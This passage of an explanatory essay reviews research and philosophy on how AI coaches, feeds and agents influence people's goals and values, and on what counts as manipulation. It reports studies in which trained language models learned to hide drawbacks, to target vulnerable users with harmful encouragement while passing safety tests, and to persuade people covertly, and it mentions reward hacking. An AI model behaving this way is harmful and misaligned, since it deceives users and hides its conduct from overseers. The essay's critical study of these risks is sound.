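If she is asked directly, the wording of the question can affect her answer. People's aims also change over months for reasons unrelated to software, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that most measures used for language models don't account for this. Kanwal and Tran leave the distances, limits and baseline for later research, so their proposal is a guide to what to measure but not yet a test that an app could pass or fail. They suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence, which would spare most simple apps.

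### Counsel and manipulation

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that any definition will neatly separate good influence from bad. Many of people's goals are unsettled, and almost anything they hear, including plain facts, can change those goals. In Byrnes's view, the everyday idea of manipulation treats free will as something that causes actions but has no causes itself. If someone manipulates Ahmed into doing something, people trace the act back to the manipulator's will instead of his. But every desire has earlier causes, and the better an AI can predict Ahmed, the less sense this picture makes. The remaining distinction is partly a matter of approval, since people tend to call influence counsel when they like it and manipulation when they don't.

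Byrnes reviews several proposals for doing without the everyday idea. One would penalise an AI whenever a person ends up wanting something different from what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but that would discourage it from telling her the truth. Another would require the AI to have no aim about what she ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits ordinary intuitions well, but argues that nobody can explain something difficult without trying to get the listener to understand it. He also argues that beliefs and desires are too closely connected for an AI to aim at one and ignore the other. A third proposal would have the AI judge its influence by whether it moved her towards what she would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result, or how to train an AI to aim at it.

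Carroll and colleagues give a reason for more optimism. People mostly do an acceptable job of helping friends whose wants are changing, even without a theory of which self should count. A friend can get Ruth out for a run on a wet evening without one, and AI systems might learn to make similarly acceptable compromises. Byrnes responds that people who become good at shaping others' desires generally use that skill to the full and call it inspiration or leadership. A highly capable AI might likewise describe its manipulation in flattering terms and so count itself as obeying a rule against it. One commenter on the post argues that a workable idea of non-manipulation may exist, because any general intelligence that splits problems into parts must somehow stop those parts from hijacking one another's goals.

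The comparison with friends works best for software with about as much influence as a friend. Ruth's running partner can see when he has annoyed her, and he has not practised on millions of other people. But Byrnes is looking for a definition exact enough to restrain an AI far more capable than any person, and a less exact one is enough for a fitness app. Even without a precise line between advice and manipulation, some cases are clearly manipulation, such as lying to Ruth about her injury risk to sell her a race entry.

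### Evidence from trained systems

Training can make language models more persuasive, at least with simulated listeners. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), researchers rewarded a model during conversations according to how a simulated listener's beliefs changed. It became much more persuasive than models that were only instructed to persuade, and this carried over to listeners it hadn't encountered in training. It also learned to find out what a listener believed before trying to change their mind. But persuasion was its assigned task, so the experiment doesn't show that a system rewarded for satisfying people would acquire the same skill.

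Experiments with real people have found changes in what they value or want. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a study of 200 American adults, some of whom talked a decision over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Compared with non-interactive AI, the conversations moved people's priorities towards what the researchers call personal focus, although the systems had no instructions to favour any values. The effect had faded by the next task, but it may still matter if Ruth chooses her goal for the year during the conversation.

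Repeated use may have longer-lasting effects. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who asked language models for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how they interacted with AI came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalisation, so a system may not need to know much about a person to affect her. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked with an AI daily for 28 days. Afterwards, those assigned to discuss personal matters had about three times the odds of preferring an AI for such talks, compared with those assigned other subjects. Such a preference would bring users back, but there is no evidence in the result that the AI had learned to encourage it for that purpose.

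Companies train chatbots to be engaging. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 rounds of improvement to chat models that serve millions of people, with engagement rising over nine months. The developers list several unsolved problems, including how to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in unintended ways. As with session length, higher engagement doesn't show whether users got better conversations or grew more attached. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds the same difficulty with a live video recommender whose designers assumed that today's recommendations shape what users want tomorrow. One change raised watch time by 0.85%, but the designers didn't separate out any gain that came from changing what users want.

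Training AI on short-term preferences may cause some of the attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that AI designed to seek a relationship increased people's demand for future AI companionship. Developers usually train models on preferences people express after a single interaction, which is when such AI seems most appealing.

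The closest demonstration of Bob's problem uses simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

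In another setting, users already wanted to do something harmful and rewarded the model for agreeing, so it could earn rewards without changing their preferences. Even when only 2% of users responded well to such encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encouraged only them. An operator who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little difference. Adding safety examples to training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations with another model worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

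## Goals written or suggested in conversation

A chatbot can influence Ruth's goals without ranking anything or awarding points. She could describe her year to the app's coach and ask it to write her three goals. She could write a goal herself and let the coach point out that it has no deadline. Or she could ask for advice about a job offer and come away caring a little more about her career, though nobody mentioned her goals. Experiments published in 2026 tested all three situations and found quite different results.

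### When the AI writes the goal

An AI-authored goal is one whose final wording comes from an AI system rather than the person pursuing it. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested such goals on 470 American adults early in the new year, excluding anyone who had already made a resolution. Participants first wrote at least 100 words reflecting on the past year, answering questions such as what its most significant moments were. The researchers then randomly split them into two groups. One group read a short explanation of SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. The other group received three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had derived from their reflections, and retyped them word for word so that both groups did some typing.

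The AI wrote better goals by the usual standards, though the people who had to pursue the goals felt differently. A second AI model gave the AI's goals an average of 4.69 out of 5 on the SMART criteria, against 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves. Human raters who judged a sample of 90 goals found a similar gap.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Own goals | AI-written goals |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 |
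| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Reflects what the person truly wants | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence of achieving it in time | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 |

The researchers had expected the AI-written goals to inspire at least as much confidence, because they were better structured. They inspired less, even though people thought they would be easier to achieve. The small difference in clarity was not significant.

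Two weeks later, 332 people completed a follow-up survey. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken at least one concrete step towards two or more of them, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. People who had written their own goals also remembered them more accurately, although the AI-written goals contained more numbers and deadlines that could have helped people remember them.

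### Feeling that a goal is one's own

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine". Psychologists trace it to having control over a thing, knowing it well and putting something of oneself into it. In the IKEA effect, for example, people value a product more because they assembled it. Writing a goal might also create a sense of ownership, since the writer has to decide what matters and find words for it.

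To test this, Chi and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups disappears when people with similar levels of another factor are compared. Ownership accounted for between 84% and 108% of the gaps in the motivational ratings. A figure above 100% means that, at equal levels of ownership, the AI-written goals would have scored slightly higher. SMART quality explained none of the gaps in commitment, importance or confidence. Ownership explained only 32% of the gap in action.

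The smaller figure is probably more informative. People rated their ownership and commitment within minutes of each other, and asking whether these feel like "my goals" is close to asking whether they reflect what one truly wants, so the answers were likely to move together. The survey about action came two weeks later, so the action can't have caused the original feeling of ownership, but something else could have caused both. Suppose the AI tells Ruth to meditate every day because she wrote that her year had been stressful, but she has no interest in meditation. She won't feel that the goal is hers and she won't meditate, because it is the wrong goal for her.

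The main limit of the experiment is that the AI chose the goals as well as wording them, based only on a short account of each participant's past year. Participants couldn't edit or reject a goal. The results combine the effect of AI authorship with the effect of having someone else pick your goals with little information. The researchers could have separated the two by letting participants say what they wanted and having the AI only word it. They cite an earlier study in which AI ghostwriting lowered people's sense of ownership of a text by about 0.21 standard deviations. The drop in this experiment was 1.38, so the wording may account for only a small part of it, though people may also care more about who writes their goals than about who writes their other texts.

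The action figures have weaknesses too. People reported their own behaviour, and one step was enough to count as action. Those who wrote their own goals could also have chosen things they were about to do anyway.

The loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with low self-efficacy, meaning little general confidence in their ability to achieve things, than among people with high self-efficacy. Chi and colleagues think that less confident people are the most likely to ask an AI for help with their goals, although the experiment didn't test who asks. If they are right, Ruth might be most tempted to hand over the writing in the month when doing so would most reduce her ownership of her goals. It would then be a mistake to design an app that does more of the writing when she is uncertain.

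According to self-determination theory, an influential account of motivation, however, people can internalise a goal that came from someone else and come to pursue it willingly, as a jazz lover does after a friend introduces her to the music. This experiment showed no sign of internalisation, since average ownership of the AI-written goals went from 4.19 to 4.23 over the two weeks, but that may be too short a time for it to happen.

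Feeling ownership of a goal is also different from having chosen it autonomously. Ruth would probably give her marathon wish a high ownership rating, even though it came from her feed. She might give a lower one to the app's five-kilometre target, even though she examined it and agreed to it. A low rating is a useful warning that she may not act on a goal, but a high rating is little evidence of how she acquired it.

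### When the AI helps with the wording

An AI can also improve a goal that the user chooses. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) gave each of 543 people in the UK one of five chatbots, which asked them to set a goal that mattered to them and make an if-then plan for it. Such a plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, ties an action to a cue, for example "if I get home on Tuesday, I will put on my running shoes before I sit down".

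The simplest chatbot explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then let people type in their own. The second guided them through the process step by step, using fixed messages rather than a language model. The third added suggestions, offering three examples tailored to the user's goal at each step. The fourth instead added feedback, checking each answer and asking about anything missing, such as a date. The fifth combined the guidance, suggestions and feedback.

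| Chatbot | Goal specificity (0–4) | Plan quality (0–4) | Commitment | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed messages | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

Guidance alone made goals more specific and plans better, and feedback improved both much further. Tailored suggestions brought no improvement over guidance alone. The researchers had instructed the feedback chatbot not to give examples and not to add anything new when it summarised a goal. So the AI helped most by asking people about what they had left out, and they had to supply the content themselves.

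None of the chatbots made people more committed to their goals or more inclined to act on them. Average intention was about half a standard deviation lower with the full chatbot than with the two fixed messages. The question was whether people intended to do the action they had just described, and it is easier to intend to exercise more than to intend to run at seven on Tuesday. People may have been more realistic once they had a real plan, or they may have been tired of answering questions. The study ended there, so it doesn't show whether people with better plans did more.

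### An AI career coach

A later experiment, reported in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026), did check what people had achieved. In it, 517 employed adults, nearly all in the UK or the US, were asked to set three career goals for the coming month. Some just typed in their goals. Others first answered written questions about their background, the activities that gave them energy, their priorities and any obstacles ahead. The rest discussed similar topics with Leon, an AI coach built on Anthropic's Claude, for an average of 22 minutes.

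Two weeks later, people rated their progress from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.02 with no support, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.45 with Leon. Leon's advantage over no support was statistically significant (0.33 standard deviations), but its advantage over the questionnaire was tiny (0.08) and could easily be due to chance. The questionnaire's advantage over no support narrowly missed significance. A good list of questions might therefore give many people most of the coach's benefit.

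The comparison may be slightly biased against Leon. The app made people spend at least 20 minutes on the questionnaire, and 53 of them quit before finishing the first session. Those who stayed may have been unusually persistent, and persistent people tend to make progress. The analysis covered only 323 of the original 517 participants.

Leon did make people feel more accountable. They agreed more strongly than the questionnaire group that the system would hold them to their goals, by 0.43 standard deviations. People who felt more accountable also reported more progress, and the researchers consider accountability the clearest benefit of the conversation. No person would have been disappointed in them, but people readily apply social rules to machines that talk. The feeling would help Ruth on wet evenings if her goal was a good one, but it could also make the goal harder to drop if her knees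 began to hurt.

The conversation did not change self-concordance, which measures whether people pursue a goal out of interest and conviction or out of guilt and outside pressure. Ownership, by contrast, dropped greatly among people with AI-written goals, though the two scales measure different things. All three groups in the career study had chosen their own goals, so self-concordance perhaps had little room to improve and there was no obvious reason for it to decline.

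An unplanned result is harder to interpret. About 40% of the goals that people set with Leon had nothing to do with their careers, compared with 13% of those set without support and 11% of those set after the questionnaire. The researchers had told Leon to coach people on their careers but to follow their lead if other things mattered more to them. The conversation may have given people the chance to say what they really cared about, or Leon's instructions to look for personally meaningful goals may have drawn them away from the subject they had come to discuss. Leon's users who set at least one goal outside work reported higher self-concordance, which fits the first explanation, but they may have differed from the other users in other ways.

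None of these experiments directly compared AI-written, AI-assisted and unaided goals. Chi and colleagues recommend that people write the first draft and let the AI suggest revisions. They didn't test this, but they cite research on creative writing in which people felt more ownership of AI-assisted text if they had written longer prompts. If goals work the same way, Ruth would do best to write a rough sentence about what she wants and then let the coach ask her for a deadline.

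### Priorities that shift while people discuss something else

*Deflecting the Value Compass* found that conversations with a chatbot briefly moved Americans' priorities towards personal focus, although participants were not setting goals. They gave written advice on three real dilemmas that strangers had posted on Reddit. In one, the writer had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where they and their partner were happier. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers had told the chatbots to act as thinking partners and not to recommend a decision.

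After each dilemma, people rated how similar they were to the person in each of several short descriptions. The researchers used these ratings to measure how much weight people gave to personal values, such as independence and success, relative to social ones, such as security, tradition and concern for others. People who talked with a chatbot shifted towards personal values by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with those who read the summary. Most of this shift came from giving more importance to their own success, while their raw ratings of concern for others hardly fell. By the third dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI, the difference had almost vanished.

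All three chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction. The researchers suggest that commercial language models lean towards the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy societies, but they did not establish that this caused the shift. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time thinking about the dilemma may have contributed. People who moved further rated the chatbot about the same as others did, so an operator couldn't detect the effect by asking users how they liked the conversation.

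The dilemmas belonged to other people, so the effect on a person's own decisions is uncertain. Ruth knows more about her own job offer than she would about a stranger's, so a chatbot's choice of emphasis might affect her less. But she might talk about it for longer and come back to it several times.

### A chatbot told to change people's minds

The effects seemed to last much longer in an experiment where the chatbot was instructed to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral they found eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the situation again. For four of the situations, the chatbot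 discussed what had happened and tried to change the rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, a control chatbot talked about neutral subjects, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

Ratings that started high fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings that started low rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Average ratings in the control condition did not change significantly.

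Some of this could have happened without any persuasion. Suppose Ruth would usually rate the manager at about 6 but today, in a bad mood, gives him an 8. If someone asks her again next week, she will probably answer closer to 6. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ones up, regression would move them in the same direction as successful persuasion. The control average stayed steady, but that doesn't rule out regression, since high control ratings could have fallen while low ones rose.

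Teng and colleagues therefore divided the control ratings at the same cut-off of 5. Immediately after the conversations, the ratings the chatbot had targeted had changed in both directions, but neither the high nor the low control ratings had changed significantly, so regression to the mean can't easily explain the immediate effect.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings also fell, while the targeted high ratings stayed roughly where the conversation had left them, so the gap between them shrank. The researchers take this pattern to mean that the persuasion persisted, but that depends on how much of the gap remained. Their check didn't show this because it compared the follow-up with the ratings given just after the conversation, not with the original ones. Fewer people had given low ratings, and for these the difference between the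 groups over those two weeks wasn't significant.

The researchers' overall persuasion score doesn't solve the problem. In the targeted situations, any movement in the chatbot's intended direction, up or down, counts as a success. In the control situations, rises and falls cancel out. Regression would therefore raise the score for the targeted situations but not for the controls.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with ordinary discussion of the same situations. Participants spent five minutes thinking about the situations the chatbot targeted, but in the control condition they talked about pets. Strong opinions may soften when people discuss them with anyone, including a chatbot that isn't trying to persuade them. The researchers could have separated this effect from persuasion by choosing the direction of persuasion at random, so that the chatbot sometimes pushed a rating of 8 towards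 9. These problems make it too early to accept their suggestion that persuasion by AI outlasts ordinary human influence, which an earlier study had found to fade within about three days.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the control chatbot equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them, but someone can notice such an attempt and still like the chatbot. Whether unnoticed influence is manipulation is a separate question.

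The two experiments differed in the situations people considered as well as in the chatbots' instructions. People in Hong Kong rated the same situations each time and may have remembered their earlier conclusions, while the Americans moved on to a new dilemma and had no earlier conclusion to remember. An opinion about a particular case might last even after the general shift in priorities behind it has disappeared, and so might a goal that Ruth set during the conversation.

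### What people ask for in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people hand such decisions to an AI in ordinary life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using software that classifies and summarises conversations without showing researchers the users' data. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's picture of reality, and for two risks more directly related to goals. One is that the user delegates a value judgment to the AI, as Ruth would if she asked whether race training mattered more than Saturdays with her daughter and simply accepted the answer. The other is that the user outsources an action that ought to express her values, as Ruth would if she had Claude write the message to her daughter and sent it unchanged.

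Severe risks of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, which could still mean hundreds of cases in a million. They were considerably more common when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. Some users asked for word-for-word scripts for romantic messages and advice on how many hours to wait before sending them, and returned dozens of times for more.

These figures describe the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone does afterwards. In a few cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted and regretted it, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed case in which a user's value judgments had become distorted, but this would be hard to see from a single conversation even if it happened often. They count deference as disempowering only if it leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments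 or actions that don't fit her own values.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Perhaps many people like being told what to do and would still say so a year later, or perhaps ratings given on the spot, like those developers use in training, may not reflect later regret. Among the conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but a change in who was leaving feedback could explain it.

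This approval is compatible with the low ownership people felt over AI-written goals. Claude's users had asked for help, often at length, while the participants in the experiment received goals they hadn't requested. Someone who explains her situation and argues with the first answer has already put in some of the effort that seems to build ownership. People can also be pleased with an answer and never act on it.

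### Agents that propose the next task

In all of these conversations, either the person or a researcher made the first move. Personal agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through a user's own accounts, can now start tasks themselves. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes the company's agents, called Dots, as assistants that learn what matters to a user and "find ways to help before you ask". *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots can keep working after the user has closed the chat, and can either suggest the next step in a project or complete it. Meta describes its rival agent, Muse, as "always working with your goals and suggesting ideas", as reported in *What is Meta's Muse AI agent?* (Combs, 2026). According to *Meta Muse* (Foroudian, 2026), Muse also helps people set long-term goals and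 turn them into plans.

Most of OpenAI's examples serve goals that nearly everyone has. A Dot might notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, or find that a television is now $300 cheaper than when the user bought it. Few people would feel that this interferes with their autonomy. In another example, the Dot helps someone launch a side business and keeps looking for leads as the business grows. If the owner was unsure about the business, she would now keep getting reasons to continue it.

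Both companies keep the user in control mainly by asking for approval. A Dot asks before it requests the refund, and Ortiz (2026) notes in *Dots opens up* that purchases within ChatGPT also need the user's approval. Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending emails. These safeguards cover spending money and acting in the user's name, but adopting a goal involves neither. Suppose Ruth's agent sees that her runs are getting longer, finds a half-marathon in May, checks her calendar and drafts a training plan. The agent has to ask her to approve the entry fee, which takes her a second, but it doesn't have to ask whether she wants to spend the spring training for a race, which might take her an evening to decide.

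The experiment on AI-written goals suggests that Ruth might not feel much ownership of the race. If the goal were only written down, it would probably lapse, because only she could pursue it and she wouldn't be very keen. That gives people some protection against goals they never really wanted, but an agent weakens this protection by doing part of the work. It can't run for her, but it can book the hotel, move her other appointments and arrange a training partner, and each of these makes it more awkward to pull out. If the goal were a side business, the agent could do most of the work and leave her responsible for something she had never properly chosen.

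Developers could reduce this risk fairly easily. Chi and colleagues propose that goal-setting tools ask "Does this feel like your goal?" and help people revise the goal if they say no. An agent could ask this before it starts any long project and again a month later, when the user knows what the project involves. It could also bring up goals the user has neglected. If Ruth hadn't been hill-walking with her daughter since March, it could offer to find them a free Saturday.

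## When shaping someone's goals is manipulation

People tend to resent manipulation even when it does them no harm. If the app manipulated Ruth into a goal, she would have a complaint against its operator that she wouldn't have if it had merely given her bad advice. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. They usually place it between rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons, and coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option. A lot of harmless influence, such as wearing a suit to an interview, also falls between these, so a definition has to explain how manipulation differs from it.

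### Four accounts

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum call an influence hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. If the app had detected that Ruth agrees to almost anything on a Sunday night, and saved its race offers for then, that would be a clear case of manipulation under this definition. The definition also clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both done openly.

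Some manipulation works in the open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. He hides nothing, but it seems natural to say that he manipulated her. Defenders of the hidden-influence view answer that if Janice could have resisted, she acted on a bad reason, and if she couldn't, her father coerced her. But then they have no term for pressure that is wrong but resistible.

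Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices. If a car salesman plays on a customer's pride and she notices, on this view he hasn't manipulated her. It might then seem that the way to prevent manipulation is to make customers more alert rather than salesmen more honest. Defining manipulation as attempted hidden influence would avoid this problem, but it still wouldn't cover the case of Janice's father.

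The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers an influence manipulative, whether or not it is hidden, to the extent that it fails to sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. By this definition, Janice's father manipulates her, because he uses her guilt instead of discussing crime figures. But few people would call a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet manipulative, even though it works mainly through disgust and may not give a smoker any new information. Sunstein could reply that the photograph engages reflection sufficiently, but we can't decide what is sufficient without already having a view about which influences are acceptable.

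Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation can explain why the photograph is acceptable. Noggle holds that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should go to what matters for her choice. To manipulate someone is to try to make her fall short of these ideals. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and groundless jealousy, but fear of lung cancer suits a smoker's situation.

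Noggle's account has difficulty with nagging. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times may get his mother to buy it for the sake of some peace, without causing her any false belief or unsuitable feeling. In 2025 Noggle extended the theory to cover such cases, arguing that pressure is manipulative when it gets someone to act against her own better judgment, which is also a kind of mistake. This covers a mother who gives in while thinking the phone is a bad idea, but not one who calmly decides that a quiet summer is worth the price of the phone.

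Klenk looks at the influencer instead of the victim. On his account, a person acts manipulatively if he uses a method to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons she has for it. He applies this to reminders from the meditation app Headspace. The reminders are manipulative if the designers send them to bring people back to the app, and would have done so even if the reminders showed users no reason to meditate.

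This definition is broad. A father who sings to distract a toddler while he puts her shoes on counts as manipulating her, because he doesn't care whether the song reveals any reason to wear shoes. Klenk accepts this result, and he also accepts that very many economic transactions will count as manipulative. He replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. His position is consistent, but it means that someone who showed that Ruth's app was manipulative in this sense would still have to show that it was doing something wrong.

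Most philosophers agree with Klenk that manipulation can be acceptable. The Encyclopedia summarises Marcia Baron's view as a presumption against manipulation that doesn't apply in some settings and can be outweighed in others. Misdirection in a game is one exception. When Anna plays online, she can hardly complain that her opponent set a trap for her, but she could complain if the operator picked her opponent to stop her from quitting, because she didn't agree to play against the operator.

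### Applying the accounts

The table applies the four accounts to ways Ruth's app could influence her. Suppose the app says openly that it shows her streak to bring her back, and that she can refuse any goal it writes. Suppose also that its chatbot shifts her priorities as the chatbots did in the experiment with Reddit dilemmas, without anyone intending it.

| | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Falling short of ideals | Indifference to reasons |
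|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed streak counter | No | Partly, since it works through fear of loss | Yes, if the designers want her to mind a missed day more than she should | Yes, if they would keep it even if it showed her no reason to run |
| Engagement feed | Yes, if the operator uses it to exploit weaknesses she can't easily discover | Yes, when the next video starts before she has decided to watch it | Yes, if the operator knowingly fills her attention with trivia | Yes |
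| AI-written goal | No | No, if she has time to think it over | No, unless the coach misleads her about why it suits her | Yes, if nobody cares whether the coach shows her why it suits her |
| Unnoticed change of priorities | No, because nobody intends it | Unclear | No, because nobody intends it | No, because nobody intends it |

Disclosing the streak counter's purpose is decisive only on the first account. Ruth may know exactly why the app shows her streak and still find herself pacing the kitchen at eleven at night. The accounts come closest to agreeing about the feed, which ranks a quarrel and a set of knee exercises by the same rule.

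The AI-written goal ranks as the least manipulative of the three deliberate influences. Yet in the experiment by Chi and colleagues, people felt little ownership of such goals, even though they could read them in full. So people can feel that a goal isn't their own even when no one has manipulated them.

The change of priorities is the best hidden of the four influences, but under three of the accounts it isn't manipulation because nobody intended it. Sunstein's account gives no clear answer, because the conversation made people reflect on the dilemma but not on how their values were changing. If the operator discovered the shift and kept it because users with those priorities spent more money, most of the verdicts could change, even though Ruth would see no difference on her screen.

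Perhaps no definition of manipulation fits every case. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen both argue that it has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, only typical features that a case can have more or fewer of. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we don't need a definition, because we can identify the feature of an influence that made someone complain and ask whether influence of that sort is objectionable. This seems more useful for Ruth than arguing over the word. She is bothered by the pressure the streak creates at the end of the day, which the operator could relieve by allowing missed days. A day off wouldn't fix her complaint about the feed, which is that she doesn't know what it rewards.

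### Manipulation without intent

Suppose the app sends each of three reminders to a random third of its users, then keeps the one that gets the most people to open the app.

| Reminder | Users who open the app |
|---|---|
| The rain will stop at six | 9% |
| Your knees have had two days' rest | 8% |
| Your streak ends at midnight | 15% |

The software keeps the reminder about the streak and starts testing variations of it. If an employee had chosen that reminder to play on people's fear of loss, many of us would call it manipulation. But nobody chose it, and the software has no intentions in the ordinary sense.

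The Encyclopedia sets out several possible answers for software of this kind. One is that manipulation doesn't require intent. Another is that it does, so the software doesn't manipulate. Some philosophers hold that technology can manipulate in a looser sense, or that its influence only resembles manipulation. Others identify manipulation by a lack of concern about how the influence works, either in the system's operation, as Klenk does, or on the part of its designer.

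People can also manipulate without a conscious plan. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who show her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan would sincerely deny wanting this. Baron argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting someone to do what one wants and recklessness about how one does it.

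"Reckless" describes the company that runs Ruth's app fairly well. It decided to maximise the number of people who open the app, let software experiment on them, and set no limits on the methods. Whether the software itself manipulates then matters less in practice, because the company can read the winning reminder and keep or drop it. Such checking is harder when a chatbot writes a different message for every user, since nobody can read them all. A company that took reasonable care might still end up with a system that plays on people's fears. It would deserve less blame, but Ruth would have the same reason to want the messages stopped.

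Klenk suspected in 2021 that machines might be able to influence people only by manipulating them, because most machines couldn't understand causes, let alone reasons. This now looks much less plausible for chatbots, which can explain at length why someone should or shouldn't enter a race. It still applies to a system that ranks videos by predicted clicks.

### Tests for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues look for properties of manipulation that engineers could measure. They consider incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find problems with each.

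A system has an incentive to influence Ruth if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Researchers can check for this by drawing a diagram of what affects what. For a feed, the relevant path might be

tonight's videos → Ruth's tastes tomorrow → tomorrow's clicks.

This path gives the feed an incentive only if its reward includes tomorrow's clicks. Even then, the feed may not manipulate Ruth, because it may never learn a strategy that exploits the incentive. A system can also manipulate without such an incentive, for instance by imitating manipulative conversations in its training data. Drawing the diagram also requires researchers to separate Ruth's beliefs from her preferences, but the system may not represent the two separately.

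Testing for intent is meant to separate accidents from a consistent strategy. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as planning how that behaviour will affect its objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. One definition they review, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, counts a system's action as intended if the system had alternatives and expected none of them to serve its objective better. This is hard to check for a language model because researchers can't easily read its expectations or objective.

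Another approach is to change the consequences of a system's actions and see whether it adapts. Researchers could simulate users who no longer care about streaks and retrain the app on them. If the app kept its influence by switching to warning users that their friends were overtaking them, that would look like a strategy. If it kept sending streak reminders that no longer worked, its earlier success would look more like luck.

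Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who is aware of an influence has been persuaded if she agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. Janice is again a problem for this division. The idea that manipulation is covert remains common in research on AI. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from her. It cites Shen and co-workers, who found that AI agents with hidden incentives could change people's beliefs, at least briefly, during everyday requests for advice.

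Covertness is hard to measure. If researchers ask people whether a system influenced them, some will be wrong, and the question may prompt others to say yes. Researchers could instead test how well users understand the system, for example by asking them to predict what it will do. But it isn't clear what Ruth needs to know. She might know that software chooses her videos without knowing what it is trying to achieve, or know its objective without knowing why it chose this particular video.

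On a simple definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Applying this definition again raises the problem of choosing a baseline, and people will disagree about which changes are for the worse, particularly political ones. Some researchers avoid these disputes by treating all intentional influence on people as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that by this standard, software that orders maths exercises to help students learn would be manipulative, since its purpose is to change what students believe.

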